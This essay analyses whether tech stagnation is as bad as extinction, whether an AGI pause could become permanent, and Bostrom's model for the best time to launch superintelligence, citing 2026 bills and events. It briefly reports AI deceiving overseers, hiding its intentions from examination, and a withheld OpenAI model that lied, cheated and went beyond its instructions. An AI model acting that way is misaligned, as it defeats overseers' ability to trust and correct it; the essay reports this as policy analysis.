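| 100 trillion years around 100 billion stars | 1 in 10^20 |

Each row assumes lives as good as today's and about ten billion people on Earth or around each star. A typical species lasts a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion. The last row uses an example from the *End Notes* that the philosopher William MacAskill published to accompany his 2022 book, *What We Owe The Future*.

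If extinction is worth nothing and stagnation is worth a share s of the best future, stagnation loses 1 − s of what extinction loses. This share is 90% in the first row and nearly all in the last. But in the first two rows, the whole loss comes from humanity dying out early. By the first row's standard, a stagnant humanity that survived for a million years would lose nothing except any improvement in people's lives.

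A billionth of an enormous future can also be a lot. If the population stayed at eight billion and each person lived 80 years, ten trillion people would live over 100,000 years, about 85 times as many as have ever lived. Anyone who says that stagnation is almost as bad as extinction has to accept that ten trillion decent lives make almost no difference.

### What a delay costs

The impersonal view counts everyone who might live, including people whose existence depends on our choices. On this view, leaving a star unsettled loses the lives people could have had there. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars, each able to support 10^10 people. That makes 10^23 people at a time, so a century's delay loses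 about 10^23 lives, or more than ten trillion every second. He estimated the loss at about 10^29 lives a second if computers built around the stars simulated human minds instead.

Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled universe stayed equally valuable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose a hundredth of the total value. Reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would save as much. Bostrom says that such a reduction is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

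The argument assumes that a life counts the same no matter when someone lives it. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about 1/21,000 of a life today, and the far future would hardly matter. Ord rejects such discounting, as most moral philosophers do.

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential risk rather than a delay, because a civilisation that never leaves Earth loses everything it could have gained by settling the universe. *Astronomical waste*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, notes that people often use his phrase for what is lost by never expanding, though his paper was about what is lost by expanding late. Confusing the two makes even a short pause seem disastrous.

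### If only people alive now count

The person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, nobody is worse off because a distant star has no inhabitants. Bostrom estimated that each living person would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction, which he considered terrible but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease.

On the person-affecting view, stagnation is bad because people now alive stay ill or die when better medicine would have saved them. Suppose progress would have given each of them g extra years. They lose those g years if progress stagnates, but extinction also takes the 40 years they would have lived anyway, so stagnation is g/(40 + g) times as bad. That is 20% as bad if progress would have added ten years, 50% if it would have added 40, and 96% if it would have added a thousand. So on this view, stagnation is nearly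 as bad as extinction only if progress would have extended lives enormously, and soon enough to help people now alive.

Bostrom thought in 2003 that this had at least a 1% chance. He thought the benefit could be so large that a person-affecting utilitarian should care a great deal about speed and weigh deaths from old age against the danger of extinction. In 2026 he modelled that trade-off using life expectancies.

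Later generations mostly don't count in the calculation. Any large change in how fast technology advances changes who meets whom and which children they have, so a stagnant world would have different people in 2200 than a world with continued progress. The people in the stagnant world couldn't complain that progress would have made them better off, because they wouldn't have existed if progress had continued.

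MacAskill thinks the person-affecting view is mistaken. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he asked listeners to imagine creating someone who would suffer intensely for ten years and then die. Nearly everyone agrees that this would be wrong, even though the person wouldn't otherwise exist. He argued that if a terrible life is a reason not to create someone, a wonderful life should be a reason to create them.

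Many people accept that creating a miserable life is bad but not that creating a happy one is good. A child born into agony has something to complain about, whereas a happy child who was never conceived isn't there to miss anything. MacAskill himself calls the subject one of the hardest in moral philosophy. *Existential risk is badly named*, an EA Forum post, draws a practical consequence, arguing that most ethical views would make preventing extinction a priority but that the priority of preventing stagnation is more open to dispute.

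### Three stagnant futures

Suppose progress stops for 300 years and then resumes. By Bostrom's reasoning, the delay loses about 0.00003% of a billion-year future. But if the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of one during the delay is 26%, an expected loss nearly 900,000 times as large. Stagnation adds only the part of that risk that progress would have removed, and progress creates dangers of its own. Even so, on the impersonal view, almost everything bad about a temporary stagnation comes from the chance that humanity doesn't survive it.

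If progress never resumes and people live much as they do today until a natural disaster kills them all, they would probably last longer than the essay's 100,000 years. The yearly risk of natural extinction is below one in 870,000, so the average wait would be at least 870,000 years, long enough for about 87 trillion lives. But war or an engineered virus would probably kill them first. If the total risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, they would last about a thousand years on average. The impersonal loss is everything humanity could have done afterwards.

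For people alive today, however, permanent stagnation is no worse than 300 years of it, because they would all be dead before progress resumed. Someone who holds the person-affecting view therefore has no special reason to worry that stagnation would be permanent.

The last case is a comfortable world that never expands. People cure most diseases, learn to deflect asteroids and stay on Earth for a billion years because they like it there. About 100 million billion people live good lives. This world achieves about one part in ten million billion of the galactic future in the table, so by that measure it would count as an existential catastrophe almost as bad as extinction today.

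That is very hard to believe, since nobody in this world is ever badly off and its people are doing what they want. Ord's definition handles this case better than Bostrom's, because these people keep their potential for as long as they could still change their minds. But if they wait until they can no longer leave, even Ord's definition counts a pleasant billion years as a catastrophe. That seems a good reason to doubt that the largest possible future is the right standard.

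### When bringing progress forward has lasting value

To analyze delays, Ord draws humanity's value per year as a curve, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Bringing all progress forward by a year shifts the curve one year to the left. The effect on the total depends on what finally ends humanity.

If the end comes on a fixed date, as it would with an asteroid, people skip a year at today's value and gain one at the final value. The gain is

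v(end) − v(now)

Alternatively, progress itself may cause the end, perhaps through a weapon that someone is bound to invent. The end then comes a year earlier too, so people lose a year at today's value and gain nothing, a change of −v(now). In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

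Suppose a year is worth 1 now and 10 at the end.

| What ends humanity | Progress arrives a year early | Progress stops for 300 years, then resumes |
|---|---|---|
| An event on a fixed date | +9 | −2,700 |
| An invention that progress brings | −1 | +300 |

In the bottom row, a temporary stagnation makes the future better because people get 300 extra years before the fatal invention. This assumes that the 300 years are safe. If they are dangerous, and faster progress would have avoided that danger, the stagnation can make the future worse, as in Aschenbrenner's model.

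None of these numbers depends on how long humanity lasts, but the value of surviving does. Ord calculates that if humanity has a million years ahead of it, advancing progress by a year is worth roughly as much as raising the chance of surviving present dangers by one in a million. He thinks raising the chance of survival by that much would be far easier, since advancing progress by a year might take as much work as everyone on Earth does in a year.

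Ord notes that this doesn't directly undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis. In the example, a million years at a value of 1 would be worth a tenth as much as a million years at 10, which is about where Ord's cut-off lies. So permanent stagnation could be a catastrophe even if arriving a few decades late loses very little value. That is a reason to hurry only if hurrying affects whether progress continues at all.

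### MacAskill's long but temporary stagnation

MacAskill worries mostly about stagnation that lasts for centuries or millennia. According to Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he expects it because innovation keeps getting harder and birth rates fall as countries get richer. In 2022 he gave a 35% chance that growth would slow towards stagnation this century, 30% that it would speed up, 25% that it would continue at about the recent rate, and 10% that a catastrophe would kill billions.

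If a catastrophe returned the world to preindustrial technology, he thinks the chance of recovery would be at least 95%, or somewhat under 90% if people had already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

Escaping stagnation might be harder. In principle, one country could restart growth for everyone. But MacAskill thinks a uniform global culture or a world government could turn against science, and a shrinking population would leave fewer societies that might break away. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), quotes an example from the book in which stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years, so it lasts over a thousand years on average.

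That average overstates the danger. If a couple of centuries means 200 years, the average stagnation lasts 1,180 years, which would carry a 69% chance of catastrophe at a risk of 0.1% a year. But the example gives a 90% chance of a 200-year stagnation, which carries an 18% risk, and a 10% chance of a ten-thousand-year one, which carries a risk of nearly 100%. The overall chance is therefore (0.9 × 18%) + (0.1 × 100%), or about 26%.

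MacAskill's own estimates of risk are lower. Leaving out AI takeover, he puts the chance that civilisation ends this century at 0.1% to 1%. If that rate continued through the stagnation in his example, the total chance would be about 1% to 8%. On those figures, stagnation is a serious danger from an impersonal view, but not nearly as bad as extinction.

Lifland gives only a 5% chance of stagnation this century and expects it would last about 600 years if it happened. He thinks AI will probably transform the economy first, and that if it didn't, some country would try human cloning or genetic enhancement. Like Hanson, he thinks high-fertility cultures could make the population grow again. MacAskill may now be closer to this view. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had changed his mind about AI and took quite seriously the idea of human-level systems within three to five years.

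### Objections to counting the largest possible future

The philosopher Eric Schliesser objects in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Crooked Timber, 2022) that, in MacAskill's approach, the interests of a nearly infinite number of possible people dwarf those of the living. MacAskill says that nobody should sacrifice present generations for an uncertain future. Schliesser replies that not sacrificing people is different from repairing harm they have already suffered, and that MacAskill's approach gives no reason to prioritize repairing that harm.

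Others deny that more is better. Hyde argues in *The Problem with Longtermism* that treating a civilisation twice as large or long-lived as twice as good leads to an applied version of the "repugnant conclusion". This is the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, an essay on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, also rejects size as a measure of value.

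These objections are strongest against calling the comfortable world on Earth a catastrophe, because all it lacks is more people in more places. They are weaker when stagnation ends in disaster. Someone can think that ten billion people at a time is plenty and still regret that humanity died out after a thousand years when it could have lasted a million. Ord similarly says that the length of the future is enough to make it matter, even if its size doesn't matter.

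### Quality against arrival

The comparison also depends on how good an advanced civilisation would be. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates surviving, which is the chance of avoiding a future worth almost nothing, from flourishing, which is the share of the best possible value humanity achieves if it survives. If the chance of surviving is 99% and flourishing is 1%, the loss from not surviving is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The loss from not flourishing is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, which is almost 10,000 times as large.

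MacAskill holds something close to this view. He expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 1% of the best possible value, and is much more worried about bad values becoming permanent than about misaligned AI taking over. Ord is more hopeful. According to MacAskill, Ord sees a roughly even chance of something close to the best possible future if humanity avoids a major catastrophe over the next few centuries.

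If MacAskill is right, raising flourishing from 1% to 2% would be worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 50% to 100%. A civilisation that stagnated for 300 years and emerged with better values could then end up far better than one that reached the stars on schedule. But if Thiel is right that politics gets crueller when growth stops, stagnation would make it harder to improve people's values.

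## Whether AGI can be postponed without being given up

Someone who thinks a world without AGI would eventually stagnate can still want to wait before building it, because people can end a pause but can't undo extinction. Waiting keeps the choice open only if they can still end the pause when they want to, and some past moratoriums have lasted much longer than anyone first intended.

### What waiting is worth

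The benefit of keeping a choice open, which economists call option value, comes from information that arrives before the decision has to be made. In the earlier example of a government funding AGI, success gained 100 points, a catastrophe lost 300, and a 20% risk of catastrophe made AGI worth 20 points on average. Suppose the 20% is an average of two equally likely cases, one where alignment is easy and the risk is 4%, and one where it is hard and the risk is 36%. AGI is then worth 84 points if alignment is easy and −44 if it is hard.

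A government that builds AGI now gets the average of those, 20 points. If it waits until researchers know which is true, it builds only if alignment is easy. It then gets 84 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 42. The option value is the difference of 22 points, and waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses fewer points than that. In this example, the gain comes entirely from learning how dangerous AGI is, since the researchers have not made it any safer.

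The information also has to be accurate enough to change the decision. If the researchers' verdict is right 75% of the time, the option value falls from 22 points to 6. At 60%, it falls to zero, because AGI would look worth building even after a bad verdict.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a series of safety tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A single test usually distinguishes a system with a 95% risk from one with a 5% risk. But a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, so telling them apart takes many tests. Bostrom concludes that developers should decide in advance how they will respond to test results instead of fixing a launch date. He adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the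 results.

Waiting is not completely reversible, since people who die during a pause can't get the lost time back. The example also assumes that the government can still build AGI afterwards, and waiting is worth less if it might lose that ability.

### How a pause could harden

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay from the debate that Alexander reviewed, Matthew Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

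Governments might ban AGI openly, as many have banned human cloning. They might also extend a ban they had meant to be short. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and went on to close all its nuclear power stations. Or they might write safety rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Building a nuclear power station is legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely changed since 1990. Barnett thinks this is partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

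The German case is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2002, after decades of organised protest, an earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, so the moratorium revived a policy that many voters already wanted. Many voters may already want AI development slowed too, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll in which American voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

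Barnett expects that officials would extend a temporary pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. A deceptive system could hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that developers could prove safety within six months, or even decades, if ending the pause required it. Regulators would also have an incentive to be overly cautious, because voters would blame them for approving a system that caused a disaster, but few would notice the cures that a blocked system might have found.

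A pause could become permanent without anyone wanting that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Suppose decision-makers give everything after today half the weight they give to today. Launching AGI brings 60 points of danger and anxiety immediately and 100 points of benefit later. To them, launching today is worth (0.5 × 100) − 60 = −10, while launching next year is worth 0.5 × (100 − 60) = +20. So they sincerely plan to launch next year, but when next year comes, the calculation is the same and they postpone again.

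AGI could also be postponed forever by perfectly consistent decision-makers. Healthy people in middle age can wait a few decades for better medicine. If such people always run the institutions that decide, each generation of officials may have good reasons to delay. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries about it more if a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

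He also thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it follows a mass campaign against the idea of superintelligence. After such a campaign, a politician could lose office for proposing to lift the ban, and students might avoid the subject.

A postponement is most likely to become permanent under a world authority strong enough to enforce a ban everywhere. There would be no country outside its control to show that AGI was safe or useful, and Barnett suggests that over centuries people might come to see technological stasis as natural. But he doesn't find this particularly plausible.

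### What would bring a pause to an end

A country that broke a worldwide ban on AGI might become enormously rich. Barnett compares this temptation to the incentive to become a tax haven. Governments have repeatedly failed to eliminate tax havens, and the reward for building AGI would be far larger.

A ban would become easier to evade each year as computing got cheaper. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, hardware progress would bring the price back down within seven to ten years. At the same rate of progress, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in 20 to 30 years. That drop would take only about six years if researchers also kept halving the computing power a training run requires every nine months, a rate Barnett cites for computer vision.

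He concludes that governments could probably not sustain a pause for more than a few decades without a global police state. A commenter replied that people and states would almost certainly rather give up the pause. That seems right, and it makes a permanent halt less likely. But it also means a long pause could well end because enforcement failed, before anyone had found a safe way to build AGI, and developers who had been cheating would then have a head start.

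Lawmakers could avoid some of this by giving a pause an expiry date, so that it ends unless they vote to renew it. Such clauses are common in American law. Roll Call's *bipartisan ai draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. But lawmakers can renew a temporary law out of habit. In 1998 Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. An expiry date would probably work better if the law also specified what evidence would justify a renewal.

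### How long past halts lasted

Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that were soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. The table includes several of his examples, along with supersonic flight.

| Technology | Restraint | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | Scientists' voluntary moratorium, 1974 | Under a year, until scientists agreed on safety rules |
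| Experiments that make viruses more dangerous | American funding pause, 2014 | Three years |
| Nuclear tests | American, Soviet and British moratorium, 1958 | Under three years, but a 1963 treaty still bans tests above ground |
| Supersonic flight | American ban on civil flights over land, 1973 | 52 years, until President Trump ordered its repeal |
| Nuclear power | Strict American regulation, along with high costs | Capacity roughly flat since 1990 |
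| Human cloning | Bans in many countries since the late 1990s | Almost 30 years so far |

The Soviet Union broke the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests in 1961, two years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, although Barnett counts the moratorium as a pause that became permanent. The treaty has lasted partly because it allowed underground tests, so its signatories gave up little. France and China didn't sign and kept testing above ground for years.

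Most of the longest halts involved technologies people could easily do without. Few people want to clone themselves, and supersonic flights over land would have saved some travellers a few hours. Nuclear power was more valuable, but countries that turned against it could burn coal and gas instead. AGI would be worth far more than any of these technologies and would have no obvious substitute, so the pressure to end a halt would be stronger. The table probably overstates how long restraint usually lasts, because bans that endured are easier to remember.

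American restraint on nuclear power did not stop other countries from building reactors, and China has built dozens since 1990. But it made nuclear power harder to restart in the United States. Two new reactors opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate, partly because the industry had lost the skills to build them. An AI pause would do less damage of this kind. Research teams would break up, but the papers and trained models would survive, and computing would be cheaper when work resumed.

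### Pauses by one company, one country or the whole world

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. A developer ahead of its competitors could use up its lead on extra precautions, a government could impose a moratorium, or many governments could agree on a ban.

| Who pauses | What ends the pause | How long it might last | What it could achieve | Risk that it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
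| Leading developer | A competitor catches up | Months | Testing and fixing one system | Close to zero |
| One government | A new law, a new government or fear of foreign rivals | Years | Safety research and better rules at home | Low |
| Most or all governments | Agreement to lift the ban, or cheating | Decades | Time for research without a race | Highest |

The lengths and risks in the table are rough guesses. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a matter of a few months. A competitor might also agree to wait if the danger were obvious, but eventually too many companies would have caught up for the pause to last. Competition keeps this kind of pause short and prevents it from becoming permanent.

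A government can stop every developer in its territory, but it may exempt its own military. Work could then move into secret programmes, with less outside scrutiny and more interest in weapons. Bostrom thinks a rule that allows AGI once it meets safety standards is better in theory than an outright ban, but that officials would struggle to define the standards precisely enough.

An international ban could prevent much of this if inspectors verified compliance, and it could give researchers far more time. It is also the kind of pause most likely to continue after it has served its purpose. If governments agreed to a tightly enforced worldwide ban, the chance that it would still hold after a century might be around 5%. This is only a guess, because none of the halts in the table combined worldwide enforcement with a technology as valuable as AGI.

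Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally close to dangerous systems, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors verified that their biggest data centres were idle. He thinks a pause is most useful at such a late stage, when researchers can test the system itself or something very close to it. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.

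### The compute overhang

One of the most common objections to a pause is that it would create a "compute overhang". Chips and algorithms would keep improving while developers were barred from using them to build larger models. When the pause ended, developers would use several years of improvements at once, and AI could advance faster than safety researchers could follow. Bostrom adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, the pause could last until someone could build a dangerous system on consumer hardware, by which time it would be too late to control.

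If chips kept getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient through a five-year pause at the OECD growth rates used earlier, the same budget would buy about a thousand times as much effective compute at the end. That is almost three years of progress at the usual growth of about 11-fold a year. If algorithmic research stopped too, cheaper chips alone would allow a fivefold jump, equal to about eight months of progress.

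In both cases, AI would still be less advanced than if there had been no pause, so the objection is about how suddenly progress would resume. The jump could exceed these figures if companies built data centres to run existing models during the pause and then switched them to training.

The objection has good replies. Chip makers improve AI chips quickly because developers spend so much money on them, and a ban on large training runs would reduce that spending. Developers also need time to solve the engineering problems of each larger model, but these problems may not slow them down much. If gw's account of OpenAI is right, the company neglected pretraining for two years and then caught up within months.

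The best reply is that governments could lift the limit gradually. If they let the effective compute used in training runs grow tenfold each year, which is close to the normal pace of progress, developers would need three years to use up a thousandfold overhang. That would work only if governments were still in control when the pause ended. If the pause collapsed because of cheating, nobody could manage a gradual return.

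An overhang could also prolong a pause. Barnett points out that people would see the jump coming and might be afraid to lift the restrictions. The longer they waited, the larger the jump would be.

### A model that OpenAI withheld

Companies and governments showed some restraint in 2026, but none of it amounted to a halt. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

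OpenAI was releasing models quickly when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched three others that month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). By November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

OpenAI used test results to decide whether to launch, which is roughly what Bostrom recommends. The pause was also very small. OpenAI gave up one release but continued its research, and it could not have waited long without losing customers to Anthropic and Google. There is almost no risk that a pause like this will become permanent.

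### The bills before Congress

Three major bills on advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would restrict developers in different ways.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Of the three, it most resembles the licensing of nuclear power stations, so it could become similarly restrictive if regulators kept raising the standard for approval. Schiff doesn't seem to want that. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) warns of an existential threat but also writes that AI holds "great opportunity for scientific advancement". But his successors might disagree, and they would inherit the same powers.

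The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would let officials limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, or limit inputs such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit is less likely than a ban to become permanent, because officials can raise it a little at a time and observe the effects. The Commerce Secretary could also order emergency halts almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into force. A halt in that period could last a long time, because the testing system that might justify ending it would not be ready.

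Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it carries the least risk of an accidental permanent ban, but it may also do the least to slow a dangerous project.

Some other proposals would prepare for a pause without starting one. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them, suspend them or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the American government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. These measures also have option value. A commenter on Barnett's essay argued in the 2023 debate that it makes sense to build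 a stop button before knowing whether it will be needed, because it may be impossible to build one later.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, which of all these ideas is the most likely to create a lasting stigma. But *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators did not expect any of the bills then before them to move soon. Companies are also pushing back. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft law from Anthropic could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. With opponents this well funded, Congress seems more likely to do too little than to ban AGI permanently by accident.

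### The lawsuit and the talks with China

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices. Two months earlier, Public Citizen had signed a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards and independent audits (published by the advocacy group ARI, 2026). If Congress keeps failing to pass moderate rules, more groups may ask for a complete stop.

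A court order could last indefinitely, since a permanent injunction stays in force until a court changes or lifts it. But it would bind only the companies in the case. Developers in China could carry on, and Congress would come under great pressure to step in. If the plaintiffs won, Congress would most likely pass a law that replaced the order.

A lasting worldwide halt would need at least the United States and China. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). China's account said that AI should always remain under human control.

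Neither government has promised to stop or slow anything, so there is no pause or slowdown yet that could become permanent. A short joint suspension of large training runs would require both sides to agree on which data centres to inspect, who would inspect them and when the suspension would end. They could start negotiating this through the new channel, but inspectors would need far more access than either country has offered.

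## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of catastrophe

If people can postpone AGI without giving it up, they still have to decide how long to wait. Safety researchers could use the time to make AGI less dangerous, but people whom better medicine might have saved would die in the meantime. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence is the most detailed attempt to weigh those deaths against the gain in safety. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

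### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

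(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The limit rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is also twice as good. It falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives.

The 97% comes from a comparison with never building superintelligence, which few people propose. The limit is much lower when waiting is an option.

### How long to wait

For the question of timing, Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p0 the risk of catastrophe today and r the speed at which that risk falls. The risk at time t is then p0 × e^(−rt), and a person's life expectancy is

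E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1

The first part is the time that people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. E(t) is highest at

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the logarithm is negative, the best time is now.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and falls by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105. Waiting a year cuts the risk to 45%, which adds 70 years of life expectancy. It also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which subtracts about 18 years, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. At a risk of 10%, waiting another year would add only 14 years and subtract about 31. The gain and loss are equal at a risk of about 19%, which is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), so the best plan is to wait until the risk has fallen that far.

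The table gives the best delay in years, calculated from the formula.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None | 0.6 |
| 20% | None | None | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | None | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Risk at which to launch | 69% | 32% | 19% | 10% | 3% |

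The best delay is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Under the formula, it is best to launch immediately if the risk of catastrophe is 50% and falls by 1% a year. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 to about 910 years, even though a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch.

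### Impatience and caution

Bostrom then drops some of the simplifications and allows that people may care less about years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, centuries of extra life count for much less, but death in the near future still counts almost in full, so longer delays make sense.

But discounting can also favour an earlier launch. If life after superintelligence is much better than life now, impatient people want the better life sooner. If life is equally good before and after, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life afterwards is twice as good, the same rate shortens the best delay from 9.2 to 6.7 years.

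People may also value the tenth extra decade of life less than the first. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Health economists have measured this kind of caution, and Bostrom uses a typical estimate in which a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much. This would lower the 97% limit in the first model to about 93% and add one to two years to the best delay in the timing model.

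| Assumption, with risk falling 10% a year | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% | Risk at launch, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 | 11.3 | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good afterwards | None | 6.7 | 25% |
| The same, with typical caution about risk | 1.1 | 8.4 | 21% |
| 50 years of life left without AGI | 2.5 | 11.2 | 15% |
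| 80 years of life left without AGI | 6.6 | 15.3 | 10% |
| 1% death rate while waiting | 8.6 | 17.3 | 8% |
| 5% death rate while waiting | None | 4.3 | 32% |

### Better medicine makes waiting cheaper

The rows with 50 and 80 years of remaining life cover the case where medicine improves before AGI arrives. AI at today's level could contribute by helping researchers choose better drugs to test. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 50 years, the best delay for a starting risk of 50% would grow by nearly two years. If it raised remaining life expectancy to 80, the delay would grow by almost six.

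Bostrom doesn't expect AI short of superintelligence to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach billions of people. But he points out that people could justify a longer wait as soon as they saw a breakthrough coming. If they were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI would harm them about as much as waiting less than ten years does now.

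Nearly finished AGI could also make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons or by raising the chance of a major war. Bostrom thinks that if death rates changed suddenly around that time, they would more likely rise than fall. If the death rate doubled to 5%, the best delay starting from a 50% risk of catastrophe would be 4.3 years.

The model's ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year probably makes waiting look more harmful than it is. The rate is derived from 40 years of remaining life, as if a child and a pensioner were equally likely to die next year. Bostrom reports that about 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. That rate will rise as the people now alive get older. If it averages 1% over the next two decades, the best delay is about 17 years when the initial risk of catastrophe is 50% and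 nearly nine years when it is 20%. This correction matters more than discounting or caution. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate used in the model for life after superintelligence, and so would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years.

Old and sick people lose far more. Bostrom concludes that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should aim for an earlier launch.

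### Hurrying first and pausing late

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI exists, then very fast progress for weeks or months, because researchers can study the real system and use its abilities in their work. Fast progress might continue for about another year, followed by several slower years and then very slow progress.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% when AGI becomes possible. The risk then falls at a rate of 90% a year for four months, 50% a year for the next year, and 10% a year after that. Waiting is worthwhile for the first 16 months, during which the risk falls below 5%. Once progress slows to 10% a year, launching is better than waiting if the risk is below 19%, so the best pause ends after 16 months, when the fast progress does. In most of the cases Bostrom models, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

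It can even make sense to speed up the work before AGI exists, to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

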